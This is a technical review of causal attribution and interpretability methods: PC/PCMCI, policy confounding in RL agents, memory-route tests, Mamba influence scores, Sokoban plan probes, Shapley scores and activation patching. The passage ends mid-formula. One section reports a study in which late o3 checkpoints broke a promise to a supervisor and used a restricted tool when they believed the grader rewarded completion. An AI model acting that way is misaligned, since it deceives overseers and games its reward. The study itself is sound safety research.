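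*Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2025) examined how poor observations affect PCMCI's results. Mysore trained agents on three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and ran PCMCI on 1,000 to 2,000 steps from each agent. If the observations describe the whole state, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so links with a delay of two or more steps suggest that the observations are missing something.

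Hiding the pole's angle or its angular velocity produced more of these links. Adding independent noise rarely did, even when it badly reduced the agent's reward. In theory, noisy readings should leave some dependence on earlier steps, so the links may have been too weak to detect. Mysore's tests were also limited to linear relationships.

### When an independence hides a cause

The PC algorithm removes the link between any two variables it finds to be independent, so it can remove real links when the faithfulness assumption fails.

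PC can remove a real link when two paths cancel. Suppose a green light makes a left turn more likely through the agent's memory and equally less likely through its position, and the log omits position. The light and the turn are then independent overall, so PC removes the link that represents the path through position. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) shows that experiments that set variables to chosen values can recover the graph under a milder assumption that allows cancellation. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) reports that near-failures of faithfulness also limit the accuracy of neural causal discovery methods on finite data.

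Deterministic agents cause a different problem. If the memory always matches the light, the light and the turn are independent given the memory. But the memory and the turn are also independent given the light, because the light's colour determines the memory. So PC removes both links and returns a graph in which nothing affects the turn.

PC can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose a high or low sound plays along with the light, and the agent follows an XOR-type rule, turning left if the light is green and the sound is high, or if the light is red and the sound is low. If both signals are random, the agent turns left in half the runs with each colour and half the runs with each sound. PC therefore removes both links in step 2, although the two signals together determine the turn.

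An analyst can look for such effects by testing inputs together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 30 inputs, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

### Correlations that the policy creates

An agent's own habits can create correlations in its log. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits* (2023). In their version of the T-maze, a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals is correct, and the agent can see its location throughout. Once the agent has learned to take a different route for each colour, its location reveals what the signal was. The agent can then forget the signal and still reach the correct goal.

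The correlation between location and the correct goal holds only on the agent's usual routes. If someone moved the agent to the green route after a purple signal, its location would point to the wrong goal. Suau and colleagues express this by comparing observation with intervention. Let Φ be the variables that the agent relies on, such as its location. The policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action:

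*R*(Φ) ≠ *R*(*do*(Φ))

The left side is the reward when the agent reaches those values by following its own policy. The right side is the reward when someone sets them, including in states that the policy never visits. The same definition applies to predictions of the next state.

Suau and colleagues tested for such habits by training agents in the ordinary maze and evaluating them in one where ice pushed them off their usual route. They trained some agents with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's runs, and others with DQN, which also learns from stored older runs. The PPO agents improved in both mazes at first, but got worse on the ice once they settled on fixed routes.

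The same thing happened in two other small grid worlds. In one, agents had to collect a key before opening a door, and the test started them near the door without the key. In the other, a diversion forced them onto a row they normally avoided.

DQN agents kept doing well on the ice when they stored 100,000 past steps, but got worse when they stored only 10,000. Replacing 20 per cent of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline on the ice. Random noise was not always enough in the task with the key.

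The mediator can therefore change during training while the signal's total effect stays the same. The signal might act through memory at first and through location later. If the agent still remembered the colour, the remembered colour would always correspond to the location, so an auditor could not tell from a log of the settled policy which one the agent used. Suau and colleagues don't measure how common such habits are in realistic settings.

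In a follow-up, *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) found that agents trained on Q-values failed when they left their usual routes, while agents trained on *advantages* coped much better. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the average value of the agent's situation. But PPO normally uses advantages too, so they evidently don't always prevent the habit. Suau also found that batch size and how the advantages are scaled could affect what the agents learned.

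### Tests on logs from learned agents

Random actions can break up these correlations. Ghosh and colleagues replaced a share of skilled agents' actions with random ones, ran a version of PCMCI on the logs, and compared the results with the environment's true causal graph. In three multi-agent games, the error fell steadily as the share of random actions rose. Adding more runs with the same share made little difference.

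In their tic-tac-toe example, two players who always follow the same fixed rules replay the same game every time, so the log never contains more than 10 of the 5,478 reachable boards. PC also did worse than PCMCI on tic-tac-toe, and its graph still contained errors after a million games of random moves.

Randomness can keep agents away from important situations. In a game where two agents had to pass each other in a narrow corridor, they reached only 13 per cent of the states that required coordination when they acted almost entirely at random.

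These graphs show how the environment responds to actions, but an auditor wants to know how inputs affect the policy's actions. Random actions make the effect of inputs harder to see. If half of the original corridor agent's turns were random, the light's effect in the log would fall from 0.90 to 0.45. Random variation in the inputs is more useful for learning about a policy.

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) built causal graphs from the logs of trained agents, including agents that played a simple strategy game. The variables in that game were counts of units and buildings, such as the number of enemy barracks. For each pair of variables, Zhang and colleagues estimated how one affected the next change in the other, holding the remaining variables fixed, and drew an arrow if the 95 per cent interval for the effect excluded zero.

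Zhang and colleagues' method produces causal graphs and assumes that the recorded variables include every common cause. A variable that affects an outcome only through another variable should get no direct arrow to that outcome, so the reader has to follow the chain of arrows to find its influence. Zhang and colleagues present the graphs as explanations of the agents' decision-making. But they built the graphs only from recorded runs, so the graphs describe how the agents behaved in those runs, not how the agents' networks chose each action.

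Choosing an algorithm to trust on a new log is hard. Stein and colleagues tested their ten methods under 33 violations of the usual assumptions, including measurement noise, hidden causes and cancelling paths. A Granger-style regression had the lowest average error of any single method at detecting whether one variable affects another at any delay (0.33, compared with 0.45 for PCMCI). But most of the simulated relationships were linear, which favours a linear regression, and neural-network policies are usually nonlinear.

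Logs from software agents sometimes record how steps are connected. *AgentTrace* (2026) uses such logs to build a graph without independence tests. It draws arrows between an agent's consecutive actions, from each sent message to its receipt, and from each action that produces data to any action that uses it. For the hiring pipeline, such a graph would connect the résumé to the summary and the summary to the score. It would show that the name could influence the score, but not whether a different name would have changed it.

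### Removing an input's traces from the data

Some auditors can't rerun a whole system but can run its decision step on edited records. They can use Adler and colleagues' method, which edits the other columns until they no longer predict the attribute.

In the corridor log, the agent turned the correct way, left after green and right after red, in 86 per cent of runs. If we edit the memory column so that green appears equally often after either colour of light, the figure falls to 50 per cent. The method therefore detects the light's influence, even though the light is not an input at step 10.

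The method would also attribute influence to the wall if the builder had matched it to the light in 90 per cent of runs. In that case, editing the memory so that it no longer predicts the wall's colour would lower the share of correct turns to about 58 per cent. Attributing influence to the wall would be a mistake if the auditor wanted to know what repainting it would do, but an auditor looking for redlining may want this kind of result.

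Adler and colleagues edit each column separately, so their method can miss information that two columns contain only in combination. Suppose two yes-or-no answers on a loan application always match for one group of applicants and always differ for the other. If each answer is equally common in both groups, neither column alone predicts the group, and the method leaves both unchanged. A model could identify every applicant's group by comparing the two answers, but the audit would find no influence.

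## Reinforcement learning agents with memory

An early observation can influence a later action through the agent's memory or through its surroundings. We often can't tell which from a log, because a trained agent's memory and position may always match. If we can still run the agent in a simulator, we can pair a memory with a position that doesn't match it to test which one affects the action.

### Blocking each route in turn

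Suppose the agent can see its position in the original corridor, where the light goes off after step 0. We run the agent once with a green light and once with a red one, and save its memory and position just before the turn. We then repeat the last step of the green run three times, substituting only the red run's memory, only its position, and both.

Three agents that behave identically in ordinary runs give different results:

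- The first remembers the colour and walks down the middle.
- The second has no memory. It steps left after green and right after red, stays on that side, and turns toward the nearer wall.
- The third does both, and turns left if either its memory or its position corresponds to green.

| Chance of a left turn after green | Nothing replaced | Red memory | Red position | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
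| Remembers | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stands to one side | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Does both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Only the last column shows the light's influence on the third agent. That column can also reveal a route the test missed. If the chance of a left turn stayed above 0.05 with both replaced, the light would be influencing the agent by another route, such as a mark the agent left on the floor.

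The timing of the replacement matters too. Suppose a fourth agent remembers the colour until step 5, moves to the matching side and then forgets. Replacing its memory at step 10 gives the same results as for the agent with no memory. But if we give it the red memory at step 3, it moves to the right and then turns right. The light influenced the turn through memory and then position. Repeating the test at each step would show when the influence passed from memory to position.

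Researchers who can't read an agent's memory sometimes infer it from success at a task. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, warn that an agent can appear to have long-term memory because the task allows a shortcut or because the agent can still see the cue. They compare two numbers. The *context length* is how many recent steps the agent reads at once, and the *correlation horizon* is how far back the relevant event lies:

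correlation horizon = step of the decision − last step of the event + 1

The light appears at step 0 and the agent reaches the junction at step 10, a span of 10 − 0 + 1 = 11 steps. A recurrent agent reads one step at a time, so it needs long-term memory. A transformer that reads the last 11 steps still has the light among its inputs at the junction, so direct attribution could give the light a score above zero. Making the corridor longer than the context prevents this, but an agent could still keep track of the light by standing to one side of the corridor.

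### Influence carried by a state-space model

For some networks we can write down the memory route as a short formula. State-space models, such as the Mamba family of language and vision models, update their memory with matrices:

- *h*ₖ = *A*ₖ*h*ₖ₋₁ + *B*ₖ*u*ₖ
- *y*ₖ = *C*ₖ*h*ₖ

Here *u*ₖ is the input at step *k*, *h*ₖ is the memory and *y*ₖ is the output. *B* writes the input into memory, *A* (the state-transition matrix) determines how much of the old memory survives, and *C* reads the memory out. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, multiply the matrices along each path from an input to an output and add up the sizes of the products. For this recurrence, an input at step *k* of a sequence that ends at step *L* has the score:

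score(*k*) = ‖*C*ₖ*B*ₖ‖ + Σⱼ₌ₖ₊₁ᴸ ‖*C*ⱼ*A*ⱼ…*A*ₖ₊₁*B*ₖ‖

The first term is the direct influence on the output at the same step. The sum is the influence on later outputs through the state-transition matrices. Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose that every matrix is a single number, with *B* = *C* = 1 and *A* = 0.9, and that the sequence runs from step 0 to step 10. The light at step 0 has a direct influence of 1 and a carried influence of 0.9 + 0.81 + … + 0.35, or 5.86. An input at step 10 has a direct influence of 1 and no carried influence.

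Mabrok and Zafari first scored each input only by its effect on the final memory. In this example, the light scores 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and the input at step 10 scores 1. On images, which the model reads as long sequences of patches, the scores of early patches shrank toward zero, and the heatmaps highlighted the corners where the scans start and end. Mabrok and Zafari call this "vanishing influence" and regard it as an artefact, because their image classifiers average the outputs of all steps and don't use the final memory directly. Adding up the influence on every output suits those classifiers but not the corridor, where only the output at step 10 determines the turn. The relevant score for the light is therefore 0.35, which reflects actual fading in the agent's memory.

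The choice of sum also affects what the scores seem to show about language models. In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) applied the score to three Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The last third of the layers had average scores 6 to 11 times as high as the first third. Prompt tokens scored higher than generated tokens, and Mabrok and Zafari interpret this as a sign that the prompt mainly drives the output. But prompt tokens come earlier, so their scores add up over more later outputs and would tend to be higher even if the model treated every token alike.

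The paper also reports a bias toward recent information. In the model trained on the most carefully filtered data, prompts with the key instruction at the end had a mean score of 282, compared with 254 when it came at the start. These scores are averages over all the tokens in a text, so they don't show that the instruction itself had more influence when it came last.

A score based on norms has other limits:

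- It has no sign. The algorithm for language models takes absolute values before multiplying, so two parts of memory with opposite effects on an output both add to the score even if they cancel.
- It treats the matrices as fixed, but Mamba computes them from the tokens. If a token causes the model to erase what it had stored, the formula leaves out that effect.
- A high score means that a large change could pass through the memory. It doesn't mean that replacing the token with a plausible alternative would change the output.

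Mabrok and Zafari measured how the language models' scores varied with prompts, layers and typing errors. They did not test whether changing a high-scoring token altered the output more than changing a low-scoring one. Until someone tests this, the score is best used to choose which inputs to test by rerunning the model.

### Editing a plan in an agent's memory

Finding information in an agent's memory is easier than showing that the agent uses it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did both for an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. It has no built-in model of the game or planning algorithm.

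Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would store, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either value could be "never". They trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of activations, to predict these values from the 32 numbers. The probes did far better than similar probes that read the board itself, and their predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

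The plans also improved while the board stayed the same. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, giving it 15 extra memory updates, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate. The unchanged observation can't explain that improvement, so the agent must have carried partial plans forward in memory.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a weight vector for each label, and adding that vector to a square's 32 numbers pushes the memory toward that label. The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. At every step, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the direction that starts the long route, until the agent had gone that way. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved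 the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent's own route: probe vectors | Agent's own route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over 200 levels and five sets of vectors. The random vectors often had a success rate of about 30 per cent, with large differences between sets, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the memory in any way. The gap over random vectors is still large for the agent's own route and is smallest for the box's route in layer 1.

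These results show that the agent's memory mediates its actions. They don't show that the agent recalls something that has disappeared, since a Sokoban player sees the whole board at every step and could rebuild its plan from the current view. For the corridor, we would train a probe to read the light's colour from the memory at step 10, then push the memory from red toward green and see whether the agent turns left. The second step is essential because an agent that stands to one side might also hold the colour in its recurrent memory, where a probe would find it even if the agent never used it.

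### Shapley scores for actions, rewards and predictions

Beechey and colleagues define separate Shapley scores for an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and the agent's predictions. Each score divides a different quantity among the features the agent observes. For behaviour, the quantity is the probability of an action when the agent knows only some of the features. For outcomes, it is the reward the agent goes on to collect when it has to act on only those features. For predictions, it is the reward estimated from only those features.

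Consider the agent that stands to one side. Suppose it earns 1 for turning the correct way, left after green and right after red, and that the two colours are equally common. In a run with a green light, the scores are:

| Feature | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, at step 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Position, at step 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

At step 0, the agent always steps left if it sees green. If we hide the colour, it steps left half the time, so the light's behaviour score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. When it steps to the wrong side, it usually turns the wrong way ten steps later. Its average reward without the colour is therefore 0.50 instead of 0.95, which gives an outcome score of 0.45. The prediction score is zero because the agent's expected reward is 0.95 whichever colour it sees.

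The outcome score at step 0 includes influence through the environment because the run continues after the agent acts, but it can still miss influence through memory. The agent that remembers the colour walks forward at step 0 whatever it sees, so hiding the light from its policy at that step changes neither its action nor its reward. We would have to hide the light from the memory update as well. Beechey and colleagues define the policy as a function of the current state, so we need to include this agent's memory or its whole history in the state to apply their scores to it.

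Shapley values can also detect inputs that can substitute for each other. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament where three parties have 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats. Any two of them form a majority, so if all three support a motion, it still passes when one party is removed. But each party has a Shapley value of one-third, because the calculation also covers cases where another party is already missing.

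### Rerunning a robot's control loop

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) applied Shapley values to whole runs of a simulated robot arm. The robot used OpenVLA-OFT, a *vision-language-action* policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy has four inputs: a fixed camera, a camera on the wrist, readings of the robot's own state, and the instruction. The policy reads only the current values of these inputs before producing each set of eight actions, so an early image can affect a later set only by changing the robot's position or surroundings.

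For each of 30 tasks, Kim and Park took one successful run and divided it into three to six phases at points where the robot's movements changed. They treated each input in each phase, such as the wrist camera in phase 2, as a separate block. They then reran the task from the same starting point with some blocks replaced by uninformative values, such as an average image or an empty instruction. The other camera images came from the new run rather than the original, so they reflected any changes in the robot's actions. Kim and Park measured whether the robot completed the task.

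A task with five phases has 20 blocks, which can be combined in more than a million ways. Kim and Park added the blocks one at a time in 128 random orders, which takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs. In artificial games where they could calculate the exact Shapley values, estimates from 128 orders had an average error below 0.03.

The most important input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In one group of tasks, for example, the instruction mattered most near the start, and the wrist camera and the robot's own state became more important later.

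Kim and Park then compared several ways of ranking the blocks. They replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured how much success the robot lost. They also kept only those blocks and measured how much success it regained. Higher numbers in both columns mean a better ranking.

| Ranking based on | Success lost without the top blocks | Success regained with only the top blocks |
|---|---|---|
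| Shapley values from whole runs | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Whole runs with one block replaced | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The ranking by immediate change in action is the closest to direct attribution. It did worse than Shapley values on both tests but much better than chance, so inputs with a large immediate effect were often also important for the task. On the first test, replacing one block at a time did about as well as Shapley values, which suggests that most of the improvement came from rerunning the control loop.

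Later inputs sometimes made up for the loss of earlier ones. Kim and Park studied pairs of blocks that seemed redundant, meaning that the two together added less to success than the sum of their separate contributions. When they replaced the earlier block in such a pair, the later block's contribution to the success rate rose from 2.5 to 8.2 percentage points. Some rise was inevitable because they had selected the pairs for this overlap, so only its size is informative.

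The robot could also succeed by a different path. Kim and Park examined one redundant pair in each of 29 tasks. In 62.5 per cent of these pairs, the later input helped rescue the task without bringing the gripper back toward its original path. An auditor would therefore find a large effect of the early input by comparing paths, but might find almost none by comparing success rates.

The study covers one policy in simulation, and the phases come from a single successful run per task. The scores also depend on what replaces the missing input. Across four kinds of replacement, including blur and noise, the block rankings had correlations between 0.73 and 0.82.

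### A change that attention maps missed

Many robot policies are transformers, and researchers often use *attention maps* to judge what such a policy relies on. These maps show attention weights, which determine how much a layer takes from each part of the image. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) found that the maps can stay nearly the same when the policy's use of an image changes.

Researchers noticed that in the last layers of a robot policy called π0.5, the activations that produce the robot's actions became less sensitive to the object the robot was supposed to handle. To correct this, they changed how the last third of the layers update those activations. Each layer normally adds its own update, but the modified version adds a running average of its own update and those of the layers before it. The network's weights stay the same.

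Zhao and colleagues measured the result in three ways:

- They covered the object in the image and recorded how far the final layer's activations moved. The modification raised the relative change from 0.056 to 0.087. Covering the same area of background had a smaller effect.
- They calculated how much of the gradient of the robot's action with respect to the image fell on the object. This share rose in all five sets of tasks.
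- They calculated the share of attention on the object. It stayed close to its original value in every layer.

The robot's behaviour also changed. Its success rate rose from 6.8 to 18.8 per cent on familiar tasks whose goals Zhao and colleagues had altered, but fell slightly on three of the other four sets of tasks. The overall average rose only from 48.2 to 50.1 per cent.

An attention map doesn't show what the network does with information after a layer takes it in, and this modification acts at that later stage. An auditor who compared only the maps would have concluded that the two versions used the object equally. Direct attribution with gradients did detect the difference, because the object was in the current image for both versions and the gradient could be traced back to it.

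### When the cause is in the weights

Some causes of an agent's behaviour are not in any of its inputs. If one corridor agent were trained where a green light meant the reward was on the left, and another where it meant the right, they would turn in opposite directions on seeing the same green light. Changing the light would show that each agent responds to it, but the reason they differ is in their weights. To study a cause like this, we have to change the weights and keep the inputs the same.

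During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a language model's outputs. A model that tries to please the grader and a model that tries to do what its users or developers want will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what those people want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

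Højmark and colleagues trained the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described a grader's preference as fact. They could have stated the preference in the prompt, as an ordinary input, but models sometimes recognised such statements as a test. One model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that the graders would reward this.

Changing one belief would not have been enough. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain style of code and starts to use it, the model might simply have inferred that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader preferred *f* and another party preferred the opposite, and the second copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated:

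gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the other party prefers it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The method was tested on three versions of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the developer's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

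The main experiment used checkpoints saved during the training of OpenAI's o3, from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete its task without the tool. The other party here is OpenAI's leadership. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
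|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the blog post on the study, reports the same pattern in a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely during training to adopt the grader's preferred coding style over that of users or developers. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to two other parties, such as users and developers, the model's tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little.

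As a side effect, training on either set of documents reduced promise-breaking at the early checkpoint to well below its original rate, perhaps because so many of the documents discussed honesty. Comparing the two copies removes such an effect if it is equally strong in both. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents for length, number and tone, but they can't rule out some other difference that favoured one party.

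## Paths inside a language model

Researchers trace an input's influence inside a language model by exchanging activations between two runs, much as we exchanged the corridor agent's memories. They could make the exchange in thousands of places, and the result can depend on which they choose.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens and, for each token's position, keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. The list starts as a description of the token, and each layer adds its outputs to the running total. At the last position, the model turns the final total into a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, then converts these logits into probabilities.

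Two kinds of component add to the stream:

- An *attention head* brings information to a position from that position and earlier ones. Its *attention pattern* sets how much it takes from each.
- An *MLP*, a small neural network, transforms the information at one position and has no access to the others.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that only components at the last position can affect the answer directly. Information at an earlier position has to pass through at least one attention head.

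### Influence through another position

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) traces how a small four-layer model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. Attention in the last layer brings information about the princess's sex to the position of "lost", where the model makes this prediction. When the researchers removed the part of that layer's weights that adds this information, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

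Sometimes a position in between absorbs a word's information first. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", which GPT-2 completes with "athan". The simplest explanation has three steps:

1. At the position of the first "athan", an early head records that the previous token was "N".
2. At the final "N", a later head attends to the position with that record.
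3. The later head copies "athan" from there to the last position, which raises the logit of "athan".

The first "N" therefore acts through the position of "athan". If we changed the first "N" but kept the recorded residual stream at "athan", the later head would still find its match, so the first "N" would score zero, as the light does when we hold the agent's memory fixed.

The same gap appears for whole layers. McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct effect on the answer in a model with 7 billion parameters, then *ablated* the layer by replacing its output with values from other prompts. Ablating early layers changed the answer considerably, although those layers had almost no direct effect.

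### Patching in both directions

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted one):

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the answer.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its saved value from the clean run.

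If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the component probably carries information about the landmark. Researchers call this test *denoising*. In the reverse test, *noising*, they put a corrupted value into a clean run and see how much worse the answer gets.

| Direction | Prompt | Value inserted | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | corrupted | clean | pure indirect effect |
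| Noising | clean | corrupted | total indirect effect |

Here the corrupted prompt is the baseline and the clean prompt is the changed input. As with the exchanged memories, the two results differ by the interaction.

### Following one path

Patching a component affects everything that depends on it. *Path patching* changes the input along chosen paths only. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain it with a network of two functions, *f*₀ and *f*₁, that each add to a running total:

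- *A* = *x* + *f*₀(*x*)
- output = *A* + *f*₁(*A*)

The input reaches the output along four paths. Path patching gives each path its own copy of the input:

output = *x*₀ + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *f*₁(*x*₂ + *f*₀(*x*₃))

Suppose *f*₀ doubles its input, *f*₁ squares its input, the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. The clean output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 and the corrupted output is 0. We can now compare three tests:

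- To remove only the path through both functions, we set *x*₃ to 0 and leave the rest at 1. The output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, a fall of 8.
- To restore only that path, we set *x*₃ to 1 and the rest to 0. The output is 4, a rise of 4.
- To remove everything that passes through *f*₀, we set *x*₁ and *x*₃ to 0. The output is 2, a fall of 10.

The first two tests measure a path-specific effect. Their results differ because *f*₁ squares the sum of *x*₂ and *f*₀(*x*₃), so the two paths interact.

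Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the explanation of "Nathan" on a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They kept the original text on the paths included in the explanation and used unrelated text on all other paths into the later heads. On their scale, 100 per cent means the model's error stays the same on every token, and 0 per cent means the explanation does no better than treating the later heads as unimportant. The simple explanation scored 28.2 per cent. Adding paths through early heads that attend to their own position raised the score to 48.6 per cent, so an auditor who tested only the expected paths would have missed much of the influence.

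According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), exact patching needs a separate run to test each connection between a model's components, and GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has about 10,000 connections. Gradients can estimate all the effects in a few passes, but they underestimate a connection's effect if small changes to the recorded values barely change the outcome. An important connection can then score close to zero, as the hand's total did in Blackjack.

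### Direct edges and their sum

An ordinary gradient between two components combines the effects of every path between them. Holding everything in between constant leaves only the effect of the direct path, as with the corridor agent's memory.

To isolate direct edges, Bushnaq and colleagues divide a model's weight matrices into small pieces and stop the gradient at every piece except the source. They multiply the resulting gradient by the source's activation and by an estimate of how much the source matters on a given prompt. Direct edges can skip layers, because anything a piece adds to the residual stream remains available to later layers.

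*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with *features*, units that often respond to recognisable concepts, such as the word "digital". It then builds *attribution graphs*, whose arrows, or edges, represent the direct effects among tokens, features and possible answers. A token can influence an answer indirectly even when the direct edge between them is zero, so the paper adds up the edges along every path from one to the other.

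To calculate total influence, they take the size of each arrow, ignoring its sign, and scale the arrows into each point so that they sum to 1. If *A* is the matrix of these numbers, *A*² covers paths of two arrows, *A*³ covers paths of three, and so on:

total influence = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

Here *I* is the identity matrix. Suppose a word has no arrow to the answer but supplies half the input to feature F and all the input to feature G. If F and G supply 0.8 and 0.2 of the answer's input, the word's direct influence is zero and its total influence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6. Because the calculation ignores signs, two paths that cancel each other would still give a positive score.

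Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by ablating features on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of the ablation. Anthropic, the AI company where they did this work, has released tools for making such graphs for models with public weights.

The graphs leave out one important route of influence because they treat attention patterns as fixed. They show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns. The first "N" in the "Nathan" prompt would also be missing from a graph, since it affects where the later head attends. The ablation experiments can't reveal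 such influence either, because they also kept attention patterns fixed.

Simplifying a graph can create more false zeros. Bushnaq and colleagues found that six pieces of their small model were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895 when they switched off everything else. The other pieces could still affect the prediction, even though the six-piece graph left them out. When the researchers switched those pieces off only partially, in whatever combination did the most damage, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a graph of 150 pieces, the probability under the same test was 0.443.

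In another example, the model had to close an angle bracket after "< u , v" and gave the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing one layer's attention output at the last position lowered this to 0.015. But when the researchers had switched off every piece of the model outside the graph, the same removal left the probability at about 1.

### When the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the direction of patching matters. For each attention head, they calculated the pure and total indirect effects with exact patching, then compared the two rankings of heads. A rank correlation of 1 means both directions give the same order.

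| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a verb to its subject | one word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Complete a sentence with the right name | the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Complete a sentence with the right name | all names new, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Complete a sentence with the right name | all names new, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

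The name task is *indirect-object identification*. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the right answer is "Mary". The outcome is Mary's logit minus John's. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023) had already identified a *circuit* for this task, consisting of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Some of its heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and heads called *name movers* copy the remaining name to the last position.

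These are average results for five heads over 1,000 pairs of prompts, where the corrupted prompts had new names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
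| L3H0 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| L10H7 | favours the wrong name | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest pure indirect effect of any head. Inserting its clean output into a corrupted run raises the outcome by 2.575. But replacing its output in a clean run lowers the outcome by only 0.294, and the head ranks 12th by this measure. The model resembles the agent that turned left if it either saw or remembered green, because the rest of the model can largely produce the outcome without L9H9.

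L5H5 and L3H0 resemble the agent that had to both see and remember green. Their outputs have almost no effect in a corrupted run, where the other heads have no repeated name to process. In a clean run, L5H5 has the second-largest effect of all 144 heads. An auditor would dismiss both heads if they used only denoising, and would underestimate L9H9 if they used only noising.

The pure indirect effect also varied widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation was larger than the absolute value of its average.

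Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on three things:

interaction = δ_M × *H* × δ_B

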